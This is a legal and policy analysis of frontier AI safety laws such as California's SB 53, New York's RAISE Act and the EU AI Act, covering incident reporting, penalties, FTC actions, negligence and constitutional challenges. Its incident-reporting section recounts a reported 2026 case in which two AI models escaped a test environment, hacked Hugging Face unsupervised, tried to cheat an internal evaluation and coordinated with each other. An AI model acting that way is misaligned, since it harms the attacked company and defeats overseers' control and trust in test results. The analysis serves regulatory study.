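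> *Illustration.* Each large frontier developer must pay an annual fee to the regulator, which must choose and pay an evaluator for that developer. The developer must give the evaluator the same access to records, models and staff as its own risk assessors have, and may not end the assignment. The developer may redact the public report only to protect security or trade secrets. The evaluator must disclose each redaction and state whether any conclusion depends on the redacted material.

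Under this clause, a developer could not dismiss an evaluator for reaching a conclusion the developer disliked. The regulator could still appoint a lenient evaluator, so the evaluator's published reasons would matter as much as the fee.

### Incident reports and the Hugging Face attack

California's lawmakers meant SB 53 to produce evidence from tests of what might happen and from incidents that have occurred. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the act as a way to learn about AI risks before making further policy, and say the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

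The act's first big test came with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The two OpenAI models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation, and they coordinated with each other through messaging boards without human involvement, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition in the law that the California Legislature passed covers four kinds of event:

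| What SB 53 counts | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or change or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | Not met: no reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Apparently not met: no reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no reported injury |
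| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack fell short of the reporting threshold. The first three rows explain why it could say so. The first and third require a physical injury, which a cyberattack rarely causes. The second seems to require the catastrophe itself, although a lawyer could argue that any harm counts if it comes from the kind of danger the act describes.

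The fourth row gives some support to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which calls it unclear whether the attack met the threshold. Breaking out of a test environment subverts a control, but exploiting a software flaw does not obviously deceive anyone. The attempt to cheat is better evidence of deception, because it would have given OpenAI a false test result. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, not whether they would deceive it.

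That leaves "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is as open to argument as any company's threshold. The state could point out that the models attacked a real company for about two and a half days without human direction, which resembles the unsupervised cyberattacks in the act's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that the damage was far below $1 billion and that it has since strengthened its controls. The developer judges this first, when it decides whether to file a report. Bauer-Kahan's office notes that much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from voluntary disclosure.

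The injury requirement is the easiest part to fix. The FRONTIER Act's July summary lists loss of control as an incident without mentioning injury, so on that wording OpenAI would have had to report the attack. AB 1 would extend California's definition to cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents and shorten the deadlines to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was already reportable under the AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be.

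A broad definition has its own cost. If OpenAI had owed a full report within a day for each of the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit, the state would have received dozens of hasty accounts from one company, and its staff might have missed the important one. A short notice followed by a fuller account would reduce the burden, and the definition can rest on facts that the company will know early:

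> *Illustration.* A developer shall notify the regulator within 24 hours of learning that its model gained unauthorised access to someone else's computer system, whether or not anyone was harmed. Within 15 days it shall send a full account and the relevant logs. It shall report other escapes from a test environment in a quarterly summary. After any notice, the regulator may have an evaluator of its choice retest the model.

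Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack without deciding how much catastrophic risk it showed. The power to retest connects the incident to the capability threshold. A break-in at a real company is better evidence about "reasonably hardened targets" than a result from a simulated network. A regulator should be able to act on that evidence even if the model had failed all 59 runs.

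## Penalties, other legal routes and court challenges

Suppose California's Attorney General obtains records showing that Alder released its hacking model without the outside test it had promised in its framework. Alder has broken SB 53, and the state can recover at most $1 million for that violation.

### What a breach costs

The three state laws penalize nearly the same breaches, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The Illinois law also penalizes failure to have the annual audit. Under all three laws, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law set a higher maximum for repeat violations. In the EU, Article 101 of the AI Act ties the maximum fine to the developer's size.

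| Law | Highest fine | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% of revenue | 0.002% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| New York and Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €15 million, or about 3% | $1.5 billion |

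New York originally set its maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

If a breach saves $50 million and has a one-in-five chance of being penalized, as assumed earlier, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million to make the breach unprofitable. The EU's maximum for the larger developer is six times that. To reach $250 million, California's Attorney General would have to prove 250 violations, and SB 53 does not explain how to count them. Releasing a model without a promised test could count as one violation, or as one for every day or every customer. A drafter who sets a fine "per violation" should define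 what counts as one violation.

The European fine is harder to impose than California's because the Commission has to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A small fine may cost a company more than its face value, since a public finding that the company broke its safety promises can drive away customers and help other people sue.

### Orders to stop

An order to suspend a model can prevent the harm, whereas a fine comes after the release. A suspension can also cost the developer far more than a fine. If one model brings in a fifth of the larger developer's revenue, each day of suspension costs about $27 million, or 27 times California's maximum fine.

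In the EU, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that does not comply. California's SB 53 does not expressly empower anyone to stop a release. It does let employees who report dangers seek a court order against retaliation, so a developer's lawyer could argue that the legislature knew how to authorise court orders and chose not to do so for releases.

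California's unfair competition law lets courts forbid unlawful business practices, and SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. The state's attorney general could therefore argue that a developer commits an unlawful practice when it breaks its framework, and ask a court to suspend the model. New York's attorney general has a similar power to act against businesses that repeatedly or persistently break the law.

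New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The stated penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

A drafter should still write the power to stop a release into the statute. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), which involved a local law that expressly allowed injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it), California's Supreme Court held that if the government shows it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut that presumption.

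The order must also be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a "reasonably designed" data security programme, because the order did not make clear what the company had to do. A court order requiring Birch to install "appropriate" filters would have the same problem.

> *Illustration.* If a developer releases a model without a safeguard that this Act or the developer's framework requires, a court may, at the Attorney General's request, order the developer to suspend the model, or the functions the safeguard concerns, until the safeguard is in place. The developer is also liable for a penalty of up to 0.1 percent of its previous year's revenue for each week of the breach.

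The maximum under this clause would be $500,000 a week for the smaller developer and $50 million a week for the larger one, so five weeks would cost the larger company $250 million. Being able to suspend only some functions matters because a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on a model. No order can retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, so the state has to act before an open model is released. Some pending federal and California bills would let officials suspend a model themselves in an emergency.

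### Safety promises to customers

A voluntary threshold can have legal force even where no AI statute applies. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC has used it since the 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies. To prove deception, the agency must show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

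If Alder advertised that it releases hacking models only after an outside test, and then skipped the test, the FTC would have a straightforward case. Birch promised only "appropriate safeguards", which is closer to an opinion, so the FTC would probably need internal records, such as a message in which Birch's engineers called the filters inadequate a week before the release. A hedged promise, such as Anthropic's promise to hold back a model only while it believes it has a significant lead, is even harder to enforce.

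Deception law protects customers who rely on a claim, but the victim of a cyberattack may never have heard of the developer's framework. The ban on unfair practices is more useful here because it applies even if the developer promised nothing. To enforce it, the FTC has to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

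For a first deceptive claim, the FTC can usually obtain only an order, but it can seek fines if the company then breaks that order. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. A safety promise could become binding in the same way, with potential penalties far above those in SB 53.

The FTC is now examining AI developers under this law. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The marketing material matters because a deception case requires a claim that reached customers. An FTC spokesperson said the inquiry concerns potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues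 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence for possible litigation, and they are not accusations of lawbreaking. Also on October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The company had also warned investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC said people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, but did not name them. The FTC Act is broad enough to give officials wide discretion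 over whom to pursue.

### Negligence suits

People injured by a model could sue its developer for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their harm. Companies' frameworks can serve as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

The leading American case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The owner argued that it had followed industry practice. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs unseaworthy, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Industry custom is therefore relevant to reasonable care but does not settle it.

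If most large developers had an outside firm test their filters before releasing a model with strong hacking abilities, a victim could cite that practice against Birch, even though Birch never promised a test. Birch could point to the lack of such testing in its defence if no developer did it, but a court could still decide that the whole industry was careless. Frameworks are most useful as evidence of custom when they name their safeguards. If twelve companies each promise only "appropriate" measures, a court has no specific custom to compare Birch's conduct with.

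A company's own framework is less certain evidence. Many courts let a jury consider that a company broke its internal rules. But New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. Otherwise companies would have a reason not to adopt strict rules. Alder could argue in New York that its outside test went beyond what the law required. Birch's wording would protect it less than it does under SB 53, because a court would apply the reasonable care standard whatever the framework promised. Birch also could not point to a specific precaution it had set for itself and met.

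Causation may be the harder problem for victims. An attacker may have used several models or might have succeeded without any. Courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the losses are purely financial, as they are in many cyberattacks. New York's RAISE Act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

### Is a threshold too vague to enforce?

The US Constitution bars states from punishing people under a law so unclear that they cannot tell what it forbids, or so loose that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this rule less strictly to business regulation. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". It reasoned that businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act, and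 may be able to ask officials what it means. The Court also tolerated more vagueness where penalties are civil, as they are under the three state laws, but less where a law threatens constitutional rights such as free speech.

A general ban on releases that create "unreasonable risk" would probably survive a challenge to the law as a whole. Courts have applied standards of "reasonable" care for centuries. In 2015, a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel chain Wyndham for unfair data security practices after hackers broke in three times, although no regulation specified the security it needed. Opponents can answer that courts have long experience with businesses such as hotels and tugboats, but none with AI models that can hack. DLA Piper (2025) noted that New York's original bill left open which safeguards were "appropriate" and which risks were "unreasonable".

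A developer has a better chance of defeating a particular penalty. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings that broadcasters had violated an indecency rule, because the broadcasters had not had fair notice. The Federal Communications Commission had decided in 2004 that a single expletive or brief nudity could break the rule, then applied this reading to programmes that had already aired.

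OpenAI could make a similar argument about GPT-5.3-Codex if the state sought a penalty based on the wording of its framework. It would say that the wording had two plausible readings and that nobody had told it before the release which was correct. The state would reply that OpenAI wrote the words and could have clarified them at any time. That reply is strong because it distinguishes OpenAI from the broadcasters, who had no control over the FCC's policy. It is weaker if a court finds that OpenAI honestly and reasonably read its own text differently from the state.

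A legislature can strengthen the state's position by giving developers a regulator they can ask what the law requires. New York's RAISE Act lets an office in the Department of Financial Services issue rules, which could clarify disputed terms in advance. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no comparable power to interpret thresholds. Defining a threshold by a named test and a passing score avoids most disputes over its meaning, provided that the regulator publishes any change before it takes effect.

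### Does a duty to publish compel speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Under *Zauderer* (1985), as LawAI summarises it, the government may generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and non-controversial information". Courts are much more suspicious of other compelled speech.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the precedent that most threatens California's approach. The state had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that this requirement probably forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects, and that the state had not justified it. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024),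 the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report whether their services could expose children to harmful content.

A developer could argue that SB 53 has the same defect, because it must publish how it defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts disagree. The state could answer that a framework describes how a company tests and protects its own product, and that help with a biological weapon is not a lawful opinion the state dislikes. The state's answer is better for weapons and cyberattacks than for harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU's code covers. An American law that required companies to define manipulation would come closer to the one in *X Corp.*

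xAI, which now goes by SpaceXAI, has brought the nearest test case. In December 2025 it challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. The law does not define "datasets" or explain how detailed a "high-level" summary must be, according to the complaint as described in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

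In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" made it difficult to find that the company would probably win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). But he saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* cautions that the ruling did not hold the law constitutional.

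xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Legal experts worry that the court's reasoning could undo other transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief filed in July, supports the state and argues that a few companies control what the public can learn about AI systems.

If California lost in court, developers might still be bound by their thresholds. The duty to follow a framework mainly concerns conduct, and SB 53 allows courts to strike down one provision and keep the rest. A court could strike down the duty to publish a framework but still require a company to write one and comply with it. The state would then have to obtain the framework privately, and groups such as The Midas Project could no longer count on seeing it. A duty to report the result of a named test is also easier to defend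 as factual than a duty to explain a company's view of risk.

A developer could also challenge a ban on publishing model weights by claiming that the First Amendment protects them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The state would answer that people run weights but can hardly read them, and that the ban addresses what the weights do, not what they express.

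A court can also refuse to block a law because the challenger waited too long to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* describes xAI's suit against a Minnesota law on AI-generated nude images, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company sued almost three months after the governor signed the law and days before it took effect. In September 2026 a judge refused to block the law, mainly because of the delay, without deciding whether xAI was likely to win. A developer that waited until late December to seek an emergency order against the New York or Illinois law would risk the same objection.

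### Can the federal government override state thresholds?

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but an executive order alone generally does not. President Trump's December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticised headlines that claimed the order had blocked those laws. The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force by March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

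The Justice Department's choice of case shows how limited its options are without a federal statute. In April it joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law*). That argument has little bearing on a cyber threshold, which does not classify people by race or sex. Colorado had repealed the law by July, but a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled it out that month (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

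xAI made another argument in Colorado that opponents could use against any state threshold. It said the state was regulating work done entirely elsewhere, in violation of the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate commerce, according to Baker Botts' *xAI sues to enjoin Colorado's AI Act before June 30 effective date*. The Supreme Court made this harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. New York's RAISE Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, which also helps the state.

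Congress could settle the matter by statute. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The three main federal proposals from December would leave stronger state laws in place.

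Supporters of an override argue that developers sell the same model everywhere, so a different test in each state would multiply costs without making anyone safer. Opponents answer that until Congress sets a threshold, an override would remove weak state duties without replacing them. Both arguments support a federal threshold, and the two sides disagree mainly about what should happen before there is one.

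State drafters can prepare for federal preemption by putting each duty in a separate provision. SB 53 gives way only to the extent that federal law overrides it. Under the June draft's wording, a state would probably have lost its rules on training and internal testing, but it could have argued that a ban on selling a model without filters targets sales, not development. If both duties were in one sentence, a court might have struggled to save either. General laws on deception and negligence would have had the best chance of surviving because they do not target the development of AI models.
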